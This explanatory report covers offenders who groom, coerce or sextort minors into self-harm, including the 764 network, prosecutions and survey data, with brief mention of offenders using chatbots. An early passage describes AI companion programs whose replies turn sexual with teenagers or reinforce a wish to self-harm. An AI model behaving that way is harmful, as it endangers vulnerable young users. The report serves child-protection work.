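# Offenders' use of chatbots to groom or coerce minors into self-harm

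## What grooming, coercion and sextortion mean

Some people who abuse children online press them to injure or kill themselves. Others blackmail children for money or pictures, and some of those children hurt themselves in despair. Either kind of offender can use a chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech using a large language model, to write messages, hold more conversations at once or automate part of them. In both cases the offender is a person using the chatbot as a tool, and the child may never learn that it played any part.

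News stories about this subject often also cover two related problems. In the first, a chatbot harms its own user without an offender directing it. A teenager confides in a companion program, and its replies turn sexual or reinforce a wish to self-harm. In Senate testimony, Lauren Coffren, who heads the exploited children division of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), described AI companions that can sexually exploit children as a new trend (Coffren, 2025, *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*). The second problem is the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse of children. This overlaps with the subject of this report because an offender can use a fabricated nude to blackmail a real child who never sent a picture. But the conversation with the child is a separate act, and statistics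 about "AI" and child exploitation mostly concern pictures. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million of the year's 1.5 million AI-related reports came from Amazon's AI business and concerned suspected abuse material in training data.

Coffren also lists two text-only uses of chatbots. Offenders have a chatbot play a child in a sexual conversation, and they ask chatbots for guidance on grooming and abuse. The role-play involves no real child, but an offender who asks for grooming advice may well have a real child in mind.

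### The chatbot and who runs it

A large language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Its developer sets them by training the model on enormous amounts of text until it can predict how a passage would continue, then trains it further to hold a conversation and decline some requests. The company offering the chatbot usually adds written instructions that users don't see, and many services let users add their own. A user-made character is a name, personality and backstory that someone has written for the model to act out, sometimes with thousands of other people. The character's apparent age or temperament comes from that description, and the underlying model stays the same.

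Where a model runs matters a good deal for child protection. A hosted model runs on a company's computers, so every message passes through them. The company can keep records, scan conversations with a classifier (a program that scores text, images or behaviour for the likelihood of abuse), close an account and report its owner. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone, outside its developer's monitoring. It may still decline some requests because it was trained to, but when it runs on an offender's own computer, nobody else sees the request or what the offender tries next. The developer also cannot recall the copy. If a website offers a downloaded model to the public, its operator sees the conversations as any other host would.

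### NCMEC and the CyberTipline

Much of what the public knows about these crimes comes through NCMEC, a private nonprofit. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Members of the public can submit reports, but companies sent about 21.2 million of the 21.3 million received in 2025. US law requires companies to report the exploitation they learn of, but not to search for it. NCMEC's staff sort the reports, identify children in immediate danger and make the information available to police in the United States and, through partnerships, in 170 countries and territories.

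A report is a tip, and it may turn out to be unfounded, duplicate another report or lack enough detail to act on. The number of reports also doesn't measure the number of victims. Images of one child have circulated for twenty years and appeared in NCMEC's submissions more than 1.4 million times.

### The definitions

Official warnings tend to use the key terms together without distinguishing them. Europol's *The rise of online cult communities dedicated to extremely violent child abuse*, for example, describes offenders grooming minors on mainstream platforms and manipulating them "through psychological coercion" in one sentence. That is a reasonable description of what a child goes through, but a teacher or moderator who has to work out what is happening in a particular conversation needs to be able to tell the terms apart.

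Grooming is building a child's trust or dependence in order to exploit the child. Greijer and Doek (2025), in *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, limit the word to relationships built for sexual purposes. The FBI, in a public warning of March 2025, used it for offenders who establish a trusting or romantic relationship and then push the victim into escalating harmful behaviour. The wider use suits this subject better, since the exploitation can consist of self-harm with no sexual demand. Under either definition, grooming differs from ordinary care in its purpose, since a good coach also builds trust and even some dependence. Outsiders often cannot see that purpose until late. Some offenders skip grooming altogether. Greijer and Doek cite a British police assessment, already more than a decade old, which found offenders seeking quick leverage over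 a child instead of trust.

Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Most modern accounts start from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out as a list of conditions. These conditions are met when an offender tells a child that refusing a demand will bring an unwelcome consequence, the child believes it, and the child complies at least partly to avoid that consequence.

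Whether someone is "worse off" depends on what their situation is compared with. A blackmailer can phrase a demand as a favour, promising to hold back a picture in return for obedience, and to a child who has lived with threats for weeks it may even feel like one. Nozick's example was a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he is told. That is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to be treated. Alan Wertheimer, in his standard book on coercion, used the moral comparison and added a second test, whether the person had any reasonable choice but to give in. Both tests work for children, provided that "reasonable" means reasonable for a frightened thirteen-year-old rather than a calm adult.

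Nozick also held that coercion has to succeed. On this view, a child who blocks the blackmailer and tells a parent has faced attempted coercion. The distinction is useful for describing events but a poor guide to how seriously to take them, because the offender has behaved the same way whether or not the child gives in.

Manipulation is steering someone by deception or emotional pressure that falls short of coercion. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, with some emphasizing trickery, some pressure, and some the bypassing of reason (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The entry's everyday examples include inducing guilt, making a person doubt their own judgment, and threatening to withdraw friendship, which is commonly called emotional blackmail. This last example is close to coercion because it involves a threat. Wertheimer's comparison offers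 a way to distinguish them, since a person has no right to someone else's friendship but does have a right not to have their nude pictures published. Manipulation is a common method of grooming, but many manipulative people have no plan to exploit anyone.

Encouragement here means urging someone to self-harm, or presenting self-harm as desirable, with the intention that they do it and without a threat. British law uses the word more broadly. Section 184 of the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm, with the intention of encouraging or assisting it. Threats and other pressure count as encouragement, so a prosecutor need not prove which was used. The offence is complete even if nobody is hurt. It applies whether or not the sender created the message, so the wording appears to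 cover a person who sends a child something a chatbot wrote. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) provides for the repeal of section 184 and its replacement with an offence that the UK government (2025) described as broader, but the new provisions did not come into force when the Act passed.

Sextortion is blackmail with real or fabricated sexual images of the victim. When the victim gives in, it is a form of coercion. The offender may demand more images, sexual acts, self-harm or money. If the demand is for money or something that can be sold, this is called financial sextortion. Greijer and Doek advise against the word "sextortion" and prefer "sexual extortion of children". They think the shorter term obscures the sexual exploitation of a child and risks making it sound trivial. Their objection is reasonable, but NCMEC counts its reports under "sextortion", so readers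 need the word to follow its figures.

NCMEC also has a category called sadistic online exploitation, for online abuse that forces children to harm themselves, others or animals. According to Coffren, these offenders aim to inflict terror and extreme physical abuse. The FBI, writing about the same kind of networks, found that motives vary widely between members and can include sexual gratification, social status or a sense of belonging. Sadistic online exploitation overlaps with sextortion but is not a form of it. Coffren describes groups that threaten to kill a child's family or to send armed police to the house with a false emergency call. A child who obeys because of such a threat has been coerced, whether or not a sexual image exists.

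### Four invented cases

A fifteen-year-old writes to her best friend about self-harm as though it were beautiful and a sign of depth. She hurts herself and wants company in her unhappiness. She doesn't threaten her friend or plan to exploit her, so this is neither coercion nor grooming. It is encouragement only if she means her friend to self-harm too, which may be impossible to tell from the messages alone. Her friend is in danger either way, and both girls need help. British law requires intent partly because of situations like this one. The UK government has explained that people who did not mean to cause harm will not be prosecuted, so that people can still discuss self-harm openly.

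A stranger tells a thirteen-year-old boy that he will publish a fake sexual picture of him unless the boy does what he wants. Making that threat is sextortion even though the picture is fake, because the boy's classmates may believe it is real. The stranger need not have groomed the boy, as he may have made the picture from an ordinary photograph he found online. If the boy refuses, the coercion has failed, but the sextortion has still taken place.

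A fourteen-year-old who injures herself at the request of an older boy she has met only online may tell her mother that nobody made her do it and that she did it because she loves him. She may be sincere; one mother told NCMEC that her daughter had responded with a declaration of love to a member of a violent group who had made her hurt herself. But her sincerity doesn't settle whether the boy groomed, manipulated or coerced her. If he built up her attachment in order to use it, he groomed her, whatever she feels about him. If he let her know he would leave her unless she did it, he manipulated her. If he also holds pictures of her and she knows what he might do with them, he may also have coerced her, since Nozick requires only that fear of the consequence be part of her reason, and love can be the rest. An adult who asks only "did he threaten you?" could easily hear an honest no and miss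 the grooming.

In the fourth case, a sixteen-year-old sends a picture to someone he believes is a girl his age. Within the hour, a blackmailer is demanding money. The boy pays, the demands go up, and that night he hurts himself. This is financial sextortion. The blackmailer coerced the boy into paying, but nobody asked him to hurt himself. If the blackmailer wanted only money, he would probably fall outside an offence that requires an intention to encourage self-harm, although he is guilty of blackmail and his threats led directly to the injury.

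### Two routes to self-harm

The girl who acted out of love and the boy who paid illustrate two routes to self-harm. In the first, the offender wants the child to self-harm and uses threats, manipulation or encouragement to make it happen. The FBI describes networks that circulate footage of self-harm among their members and use it to extort the victim further, so each time the victim obeys, the offenders have more to threaten them with. The best known is 764, part of a loose set of online groups called The Com. In the second, the offender wants something else, usually money, and the child turns to self-harm because they see no other way out. Coffren calls deaths of this kind "coerced suicide". The phrase rightly puts the blame on the blackmailer, but it can suggest that the blackmailer demanded the death, which is not what happened in most cases of financial sextortion.

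The children at risk also differ. According to Coffren, groups that demand self-harm look for children who are already isolated, depressed or hurting themselves. Financial sextortion mainly affects boys aged 14 to 17, many of them athletes or high achievers with plenty of friends. Most of those who died had no known mental health condition and no earlier suicidal thoughts, so a school that watched only the pupils it already worried about would have missed them.

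A single case can involve both routes. A girl whom a group has ordered to injure herself may attempt suicide to escape the group. Greijer and Doek note that victims of sexual extortion have seen self-harm or suicide as their only escape. If a blackmailer seeking money learns that a boy is suicidal and tells him to go ahead, the blackmailer is now asking for the injury as well.

When an offender demands self-harm, the subject appears in the offender's own messages, and so in anything they might ask a chatbot to write. In financial sextortion, the offender writes about pictures, money and deadlines, and the child is often the first to mention self-harm. A chatbot that declined only requests about self-harm would therefore not hinder that blackmailer.

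## The networks that push children into self-harm

Offenders who demand that a child self-harm often work in small groups, sometimes across several countries, and show one another what they have made the child do. Police, schools and newspapers tend to call all these groups "764", but that is the name of one network. Using it for the others can mislead adults trying to work out what danger a child is in.

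### The Com and 764

The Com, short for "The Community", is a loose collection of small cells and private online spaces. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that it includes thousands of people, typically between 11 and 25 years old. Some cells commit cybercrime, some are involved in organized crime offline, and some, including the network 764, extort children. *764 and The Com* (Daviess, 2026), a brief for the US research organization CNA, cites a researcher who compares calling The Com "764" to calling the whole National Hockey League by the name of one team.

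A school that hears a pupil is "in The Com" does not yet know whether the pupil is stealing money, planning violence or obeying a blackmailer. The networks also disagree about abusing children. Daviess describes a splinter group of 764 that concentrates on offline violence, and an openly neo-Nazi Com network that disapproves of sextorting minors.

Membership is also hard to establish. Some networks have no clear leader, others have anonymous leaders who come and go, and independent cells often borrow the name and symbols of a better-known group. So the number 764 in a child's username or on a drawing shows that the child has come across the name, but it doesn't identify the people the child is talking to. Many of the help pages that Daviess recommends to parents also mix up the names, as the brief warns, but their advice is still useful.

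Daviess also points out that this activity extends beyond the dark web. Offenders usually make the first approach in games and on social media that most teenagers already use, then invite the child into a private group. A child who stays off obscure websites is therefore still exposed to most of the risk.

### How 764 began and split

The founder of 764 copied much of its method from older groups. Just Security's *How the DOJ is Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism as Domestic Terrorism* reports that one of these groups, formed between 2017 and 2019, had already combined child sexual exploitation, coercion and the aim of hastening society's collapse. The US Department of Justice alleges that members of a second group directed children to perform degrading acts on video calls between January 2020 and January 2021, and that some prominent members of 764 had belonged to that group.

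In January 2021, a 15-year-old in Texas who had mixed with both groups started his own. He named it after part of his ZIP code and ran it mainly on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. This account comes from *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a study by NCITE, a University of Nebraska at Omaha research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

Police arrested the founder that August, but the network continued, splitting into subgroups that recruited their own members. Arrests also broke up the leadership of the oldest group, and Just Security reports that its remaining members moved to 764. Arresting leaders is still worthwhile because it keeps them away from children.

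### Why status matters so much

Members of 764 compete for status. NCITE found that the inner channels are closed to most people, and that newcomers often must prove they have taken part in a crime to get in. Footage of a child's injuries can serve as proof. David Scott, then head of the FBI's Counterterrorism Division, said that more gore and violence raised a member's stature and that doing the most harm was "sort of a badge of honor" (ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025)).

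Some offenders have linked the abuse to status. One teenage girl who had persuaded a victim to commit suicide described the abuse as a competition over who could do the worst thing, and said she had felt "very cool". An Arkansas man plotted to murder a 14-year-old who had begun to resist his demands. When he pleaded guilty, he said he had believed the killing would raise his standing in 764.

This helps explain why obeying brings a child so little relief. An offender who wants admiration needs something new to show, and each act the child performs supplies it, whereas a blackmailer who wants money has less reason to continue once the victim has none left. The child may also face an audience of several people, so blocking one account leaves the others in place. News reports that publish offenders' aliases risk giving them the admiration they want.

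Experienced members pass on their methods, partly through written manuals, so a newcomer had instructions available before chatbots came along.

### Who is harmed and who offends

The most detailed profile of victims and offenders comes from NCMEC's review of CyberTipline reports about sadistic online exploitation. Coffren told the Senate that 84% of the victims were girls. She said 75% of victims were aged 14 to 17, 21% were 11 to 13, and 4% were under 10. She also said 88% of offenders were male, 75% were "over 18" and 25% were "under 17". Taken literally, those age groups leave out anyone who is 17 or has just turned 18, but the shares add up to 100%, so she probably meant that a quarter of the offenders were minors.

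These percentages cover only abuse that someone reported and correctly identified. Coffren did not say how many reports NCMEC reviewed. Boys may be undercounted if they are slower than girls to tell anyone. Daviess gives the same 84% for girls, with an average age of 15 for victims and 20 for offenders, and warns that the data are limited.

The usual case is probably a young man abusing a teenage girl, but it would be a mistake to rule out cases that don't fit that profile. One 13-year-old boy killed himself hours after someone added him to a livestream with members of a network. In 2025 a 15-year-old girl in Europe persuaded a 25-year-old Canadian man to take his own life. Daviess reports that the youngest victim researchers knew of was 8 and the youngest person arrested was 11, while NCITE mentions reports of victims as young as 6.

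An FBI warning from Boston, which The Washington Times (2026) summarized, adds that victims typically believe they are talking to someone their own age. If a quarter of offenders are minors, some of those victims are right. Teaching children to look out for adults who pretend to be teenagers is sensible, but it will not protect them from offenders their own age.

The same warning lists signs for parents to watch for, including sudden withdrawal or irritability, changes in eating or sleep, talk of suicide, unexplained wounds (particularly in patterns or words), harm to pets or siblings, and calls or parcels from unknown people. Several of these are also common in children who are depressed or who self-harm without anyone pressuring them. The signs are reason to talk calmly with the child and get help, but no single one proves that an offender is involved.

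### Victims who become offenders

Many offenders entered these networks as victims. Someone groomed or sextorted them, and they began abusing other children to meet that person's demands. A man sentenced in Texas federal court in July 2026 had tried to get a girl to kill herself, and later worked with her to coerce a second girl, in a different country, into undressing and injuring herself (Miami Herald's *Feds issue dire warning about 'horrific' online plot against kids*).

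In another case from Coffren's testimony, a suspect blackmailed a child in Connecticut, partly by threatening to send armed police to the house. The child then appeared to ask the suspect to help extort someone else. The testimony also describes a child in Illinois who appeared in several reports, both as a victim and as a suspect. NCMEC's statistics can include such children in both categories.

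A girl who threatens another child because somebody will otherwise hurt her family sees no reasonable choice, and most people would blame her very little. But a few months later she may be taking part because she likes the status it gives her, even though the old threat is still there. An investigator who reads her messages will struggle to tell when one motive took over from the other, and she may not know herself.

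When a girl is coerced into targeting another child, that child suffers the same injury whatever the girl's reasons, which is a good reason to deal with protection before blame. Adults can stop the contact between the two children, find out who is controlling the girl, and get help for both children before anyone decides about charges. If adults treat the girl only as a suspect, they may never ask who is threatening her, and other children in her position will learn to keep quiet. Treating her only as a victim, however, may leave the other child exposed. Daviess recommends addressing both roles, with separate attention to what the child went through as a victim.

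Recognising that an offender may also be a victim is harder when the conduct looks like terrorism. In Vernon, Connecticut, police arrested a former honour-roll student for conspiring with a 764 follower overseas to direct bomb threats at her own community. They found pornographic photos of her on her devices, along with photos of self-mutilation. Her mother told ABC News, "We didn't raise her to engage in that kind of activity." The threats endangered and frightened other people, but the photos suggest that someone had also been exploiting her.

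### How much of this there is

NCMEC received 508 reports of sadistic online exploitation in the first half of 2024 and 1,093 in the first half of 2025. The total for 2025 passed 3,000, more than 125% above the year before. NCMEC describes that increase as "largely driven by enhanced industry reporting".

Until 2025, most of these reports came from the child, or from a parent who had just learned of the child's self-harm or suicide attempt. In 2024, members of the public filed 69% of them and companies filed 31%. A US law of May 2024 required companies to report online enticement, the category in which NCMEC counts sadistic exploitation. Much of the growth in reports therefore comes from abuse that companies would previously have missed or not reported, and some of these reports may reach police in time for them to intervene. The abuse itself may also have grown, but that can't be determined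 from these figures.

The 3,000 reports are about 0.2% of the 1.4 million that NCMEC received about online enticement in 2025, but they matter because of how badly the offenders hurt each child.

The FBI's figures are harder to interpret because officials and journalists have switched between counting investigations and counting people, and one investigation can have several subjects. In May 2025 Scott told ABC News that the bureau had more than 250 investigations under way. At about the same time, an FBI statement quoted in Fox News' *FBI complying with congressional record requests to 'rebuild' trust in agency* referred to "at least 250 subjects", meaning people under investigation, and included offshoot networks.

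In late 2025, FBI director Kash Patel told The Daily Wire that the bureau had over 300 cases related to 764 alone. In December, NCITE reported more than 350 investigations into 764 and similar groups. But the FBI referred to "over 350 subjects" when it wrote to parents in February 2026, and the Daily Caller News Foundation also described the late-2025 figure as a count of subjects.

The latest figure suggests that the FBI had about 450 people under investigation by May 2026, up from roughly 250 a year earlier. Alvarez's *The Void That Recruits*, an article for the charity Parents for Peace, reports more than 450 active investigations, but the May 2026 news headline it cites gives the figure as 450 people, which is the safer reading.

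That rise partly reflects how hard the bureau was looking. Patel also said that arrests had risen almost fivefold in a year, but that figure covered all "nihilistic violent extremism", of which 764 is only a part. Far fewer people had reached court. By 20 December 2025, NCITE had found 33 people whom US prosecutors had publicly charged in connection with 764 and its two predecessors.

### What prosecutors charge

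US federal law has no offence specifically for coercing a child into self-harm, so prosecutors charge related crimes. NCITE examined the records of 31 federal defendants, all male, and counted 157 charges. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) offences made up 59% of the charges, and coercion, enticement or sexual exploitation of a minor made up another 19%. Of the 20 indicted members of the 764 network, 14 were charged with possessing or viewing CSAM and 4 with cyberstalking. Only one faced the more serious charge of cyberstalking a child resulting in permanent disfigurement or life-threatening injury, which comes closest to describing coerced self-harm.

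Prosecutors have reason to prefer the CSAM charges, because a file on a seized phone is easier to prove than months of pressure. But relying on those charges can leave the child's injuries, possibly the worst thing the offender did, as background in the case. It also leaves prosecutors in a weaker position against someone who controlled a child by threatening her family and never obtained a sexual image.

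Prison sentences vary a lot. By December 2025, courts had sentenced only four of the federal defendants, to between 7 and 30 years. The man in the July 2026 case received 40 years. A Texas state court sentenced the founder of 764 to 80 years when he was 17. All nine counts against him were for possessing CSAM with intent to promote it, and none was for making anyone self-harm.

NCITE's court data include few offenders who are minors. The youngest member of 764 to face federal charges was 18, although NCMEC's review suggests that a quarter of offenders are minors. The researchers found only two state cases, both with minors as defendants, and there is no national database to search for more.

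During 2025, prosecutors began to bring charges that treat the groups as criminal enterprises. They accused 12 defendants, all alleged leaders or administrators, of running a child exploitation enterprise. Prosecutors must prove that at least three people knowingly took part in running it, but they can then cover the abuse of many victims with a single charge. Racketeering laws, which Congress wrote with organized crime in mind, similarly let prosecutors connect one member's crimes to the group's common purpose. NCITE's tables are inconsistent on how often prosecutors had used racketeering conspiracy by then. The list of defendants shows at least six people facing the charge, but the list of charges shows only two counts. The 40-year sentence in July 2026 followed a guilty plea that included racketeering.

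An Arizona indictment of October 2025 accused an alleged leader of conspiring to provide material support to terrorists. According to Just Security, this was the first such charge against a member of 764 or its splinter groups. Prosecutors argue that he and others conspired to make a victim in another country kill and maim themself, and that this amounts to a conspiracy to kill or maim a person abroad. If the court accepts this argument, it will be treating coerced self-harm as violence that the offender committed. The charge adds at most 15 years to a case in which he could already face life in prison, so it matters mainly as a precedent.

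In December 2025, Canada became the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity, which gives Canadian authorities wider legal powers against the network. According to NCITE, the lack of a US equivalent limits what American prosecutors can charge. But a listing works best against an organization with identifiable members, and 764 is largely a name that scattered cells adopt.

Britain's offence of encouraging serious self-harm matches the conduct most closely. It avoids many of these problems because it doesn't require a sexual image, a link to a group or a political motive.

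American legislators have proposed something similar. The James T. Woods Act, named after an Ohio boy who killed himself in 2022 after a blackmailer demanded money, would make it a crime to coerce children into harming themselves or others, and would also criminalize sextortion. Jessica Lieber Smolar, a former federal prosecutor, told senators that no federal statute adequately covers the coercion in these cases (ThreatBeat). The Senate Judiciary Committee said in *The James T. Woods Act Fights Online Child Exploitation*, published in July 2026, that the act's sponsors had attached it to the annual defence bill, and that the current patchwork of laws lets some of the worst offenders off with lighter sentences. Some offenders have received the long sentences described above, but those sentences depended heavily on CSAM and racketeering charges. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still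 see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the defence bill was still before Congress on 17 November 2026.

### Extremism or child abuse?

The US government classifies much of this activity as "nihilistic violent extremism". The Justice Department defines nihilistic violent extremists as people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through "indiscriminate chaos, destruction, and social instability".

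Just Security argues that these offenders' conduct fits the legal definition of domestic terrorism because they use the abuse to terrorize people and break down society, whereas an ordinary child abuser wants the sexual material for its own sake. NCITE adds that a list of child abuse charges can miss how coordinated and international the network is. Both points support assigning these cases to counterterrorism investigators, who are used to tracing people across borders.

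*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, linked 16 incidents, or 22% of the year's total, to subcultures of nihilistic violence, more than to any other identified motive. But those subcultures extend well beyond 764, and the motive was unknown or unclear in about half of all the incidents.

Alvarez reports that Bennett Clifford, a terrorism analyst, argues the term contradicts itself because a nihilist holds that no goal has meaning, yet the definition requires a political, social or religious goal. Officials have also applied it loosely. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast in March 2026 recalled that the label could cover someone who tried to set fire to a Tesla dealership, though by then it mostly referred to groups like 764 and The Com. In the case of the Arkansas man who plotted a murder, prosecutors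 called members of 764 "racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists" in one document and "violent extremists" in another filed later the same day (AlterNet's *How Trump's DOJ plans to fight extremists suggested in murder plot*).

The evidence about motives is a bigger problem for the label. NCITE uses the term, but concluded that members are often less interested in advancing a cause than in gaining status. The FBI also found that motives vary, and its Boston office said that it decides case by case whether the label applies. Its Dallas office told parents in an open letter that, whatever the motive, the networks all target "children and other at-risk individuals" (Rambler Newspapers' *Open Letter to Parents, Guardians and Teachers* (2026)).

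In *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, Klippenstein objects that many of the suspects are children, some of them former victims, and that the FBI's public totals don't show how many. The article quotes NCITE researcher Seamus Hughes, who found in interviews that FBI agents felt they could not solve the problem by making arrests and had not joined the counterterrorism section "to lock up confused kids for decades".

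On balance, the critics have the better argument about the label, but not about the resources. The FBI can assign counterterrorism staff to a case without calling every suspect an extremist, and in Boston they already work with child-abuse investigators. "Child abuse" describes what most offenders did without requiring a guess about their beliefs. The extremist label is best kept for offenders who can be shown to want society's collapse, as some clearly do.

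The label given to these networks can affect whether adults notice the abuse. A parent who has heard that 764 is a terrorist group may look for signs of an ideology, but Daviess warns that a young person drawn into these networks may show none. Alvarez, who works with people leaving extremist groups, thinks the young people involved need intervention, connection and a reason to want to leave, whichever label is used.

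## Sextortion for images, for money and for cruelty

Most sextortion has no known connection to networks like 764. NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, compared with about 3,000 of sadistic online exploitation. The blackmailer usually wants money or more pictures. Knowing what the offender wants helps adults judge who is at risk, how much time they have and whether the threats are likely to stop.

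| | For images | For money | For cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual motive | Sexual gratification | Profit | Status in a group, power over the child |
| Usual victim | Girls more often than boys | Boys aged 14 to 17 | Girls, mostly aged 14 to 17 |
| Time to first threat | Usually more than a day | Often hours | Varies, as some offenders groom the child first |
| Usual demand | More pictures, sexual acts | Money, gift cards | Self-harm, degrading acts, harm to others |
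| End point | None built in, as each new picture gives the offender more to threaten with | Often when the offender sees no prospect of more money | None built in, as the group rewards worse and worse harm |

The best comparison of sextortion for images and for money is the survey in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,953 people aged 16 to 18, 220 of whom had experienced sextortion. Among male victims, 79% had faced a demand for money or something else of financial value, and 18% a demand for more intimate pictures. Among female victims, the figures were 34% and 60%. The first threat came within a day of first contact for 62% of male victims and 37% of female victims.

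These patterns are strong, but they aren't enough to classify an individual case. A third of the female victims faced a financial demand, and about one victim in ten faced demands for both money and pictures. Wolbers and colleagues also point out that some offenders who extort pictures from girls may intend to sell the pictures, so the motive isn't always clear from the demand.

Some cases fit none of these three categories. For *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. Of the 285 who had experienced sextortion as minors, 36% knew the blackmailer offline, most often as a current or former partner or as someone from school. A quarter of all 285 said the blackmailer wanted them to stay in a relationship or return to one. Warnings about strangers don't help a girl whose blackmailer is an ex-boyfriend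 at her school, and blocking his account won't keep him away from her there. Blackmailers who know the victim offline may also be more likely to carry out their threats. Among their victims, 33% were aware of a threat that had been carried out, compared with 8% of victims who knew the blackmailer only online.

Surveys and hotlines differ on which kind of sextortion is most common. In Thorn's survey, more victims reported demands for pictures (39%) than for money (22%), but most of the sextortion reports that reach NCMEC are about money. In Britain, boys made 98% of the 394 sextortion reports that children sent to the Report Remove helpline in 2025, according to The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026). One possible reason is that a boy has less to lose by reporting a stranger abroad than a girl has by reporting someone she knows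 and may still love or fear. A service that plans only from its own reports could easily overlook these girls.

The surveys also disagree about how many children experience sextortion. Thorn's figure for 13- to 17-year-olds was 20% in late 2024 and 6% a year later, in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), although the question had hardly changed. Thorn suggests that the age of the respondents and the order of the questions may explain part of the difference between its surveys. The gap is wide enough that neither a single percentage nor a trend drawn from two different surveys deserves much confidence.

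### Financial sextortion

NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, or 137 a day, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Coffren gave a lower figure for 2024, "more than 33,000", in her December 2025 testimony. NCMEC's annual report gives a 37% rise in daily reports, which implies about 100 a day in 2024 and fits the higher figure better. Some of the growth probably comes from the 2024 law that required companies to report more.

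Many of these offenders are in organized groups. In a 2024 analysis of NCMEC's reports, Thorn found that the main perpetrators were international groups operating mostly from Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, and that 90% of victims were boys aged 14 to 17. They often pose as a girl, persuade a boy to send a nude picture, then immediately demand money. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC said in Axios' *AI's darkest turn* that staff noticed in late 2023 that blackmail that had once gone on for days or even years could now take a few hours.

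Paying does not reliably end the extortion. Among the reports in Thorn's 2024 analysis that described the effects on the victim, 38% mentioned a payment, and 27% of the victims who had paid said the extortion continued. The real share may well be higher, since a victim who reports the crime soon after paying can't know whether the extortion will continue. NCMEC warns that paying rarely stops the blackmail and advises children to get help before they decide whether to pay.

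Most victims don't pay. In the Australian survey, only 20 of the 220 victims sent money, a gift card or anything else of financial value, and 13 of those 20 sent $50 or less. Hotline reports probably overrepresent children who paid, because losing money is one reason people ask for help.

### Why the deaths differ from other youth suicides

NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have killed themselves after financial sextortion since 2021. Coffren thinks there were probably other deaths that nobody has linked to the crime.

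Most of these boys had no known mental health condition, and they may have had no time to show warning signs. Suicide prevention often relies on someone noticing a change over weeks or months, such as a pupil who withdraws from friends or stops sleeping. Coffren describes offenders who send dozens of messages in less than an hour, so a boy who seemed fine could be in danger within hours.

Popularity and ambition can make sextortion worse for a teenager, though they might protect against other troubles. Blackmailers threaten boys with public exposure, arrest and the loss of their future goals. A boy with a place on a team and several hundred followers may feel that he is about to lose everything at once. In three of the four deaths that Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* describes, the blackmailer demanded between $1,000 and $5,000, which few teenagers could raise.

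Shame and fear also keep the boy from seeking help. The Cyberbullying Research Center says victims fear their parents' reaction and the law, since prosecutors can apply child pornography laws to a minor who sends a nude picture of himself. He may conclude that he can't pay, can't tell anyone and can't stop the picture from spreading.

A calm adult could correct much of this. In Thorn's survey, few victims of online-only blackmailers knew of any threat the offender had carried out, although some may not have found out. NCMEC runs a free service, Take It Down, that helps remove such pictures from participating platforms. But a boy in that state is unlikely to look for this information, so parents and coaches need to tell him beforehand, and to tell him that he can come to them even if he did send a picture.

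"No known condition" means only that nobody had noticed one, and some of the boys may have hidden their distress. Other research links sextortion with poor mental health. The Cyberbullying Research Center surveyed 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 in May 2025 and found that victims were nine times as likely as other teenagers to have seriously considered suicide, and more than nineteen times as likely to have attempted it.

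That correlation could run in either direction. *Sextortion*, a review of earlier research by Ray and Henry (2025), describes a study that linked victimization to depression and anxiety but could not establish which came first. The survey also covered every kind of sextortion, whereas NCMEC's count covers only deaths after financial sextortion. Depressed teenagers may well be at greater risk of sextortion overall, even if that doesn't explain most of the deaths NCMEC has counted.

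### When the blackmailer demands self-harm

Thorn's 2024 survey gives a rough idea of how often blackmailers demand self-harm. Of the 285 respondents who had experienced sextortion as minors, 9% (about 26 people) said the blackmailer wanted them to physically hurt themselves.

With so few cases, the differences between groups are only hints. The demand was more common when the victim believed the blackmailer was another minor (14%) than when they believed it was an adult (7%). It was slightly more common when the victim knew the blackmailer offline (11%) than when they knew them only online (8%). Among LGBTQ+ victims, 18% reported it, compared with 6% of others.

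Thorn's 9% figure doesn't measure how many victims encountered a sadistic network. Thorn asked what the blackmailer wanted, but its published demand categories don't separate a group seeking status from a vindictive ex-boyfriend. Respondents described only their first experience, so the figure leaves out later demands. Thorn also recruited everyone under 18 through a parent or other caregiver, who had to consent, so a child still under an offender's control and hiding it from her parents was unlikely to take part.

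Thorn's newer survey put the share at 14%, but that is not evidence of an increase. Only 4% of its 1,003 respondents, aged 9 to 17, had experienced sextortion, so the 14% represents about six children.

In the 2024 survey, 15% of victims had hurt themselves in response to the sextortion, while 9% had faced a demand to do so. Some victims therefore hurt themselves without being told to, as the boys in financial cases do. Adults should ask victims about self-harm whatever the blackmailer wanted.

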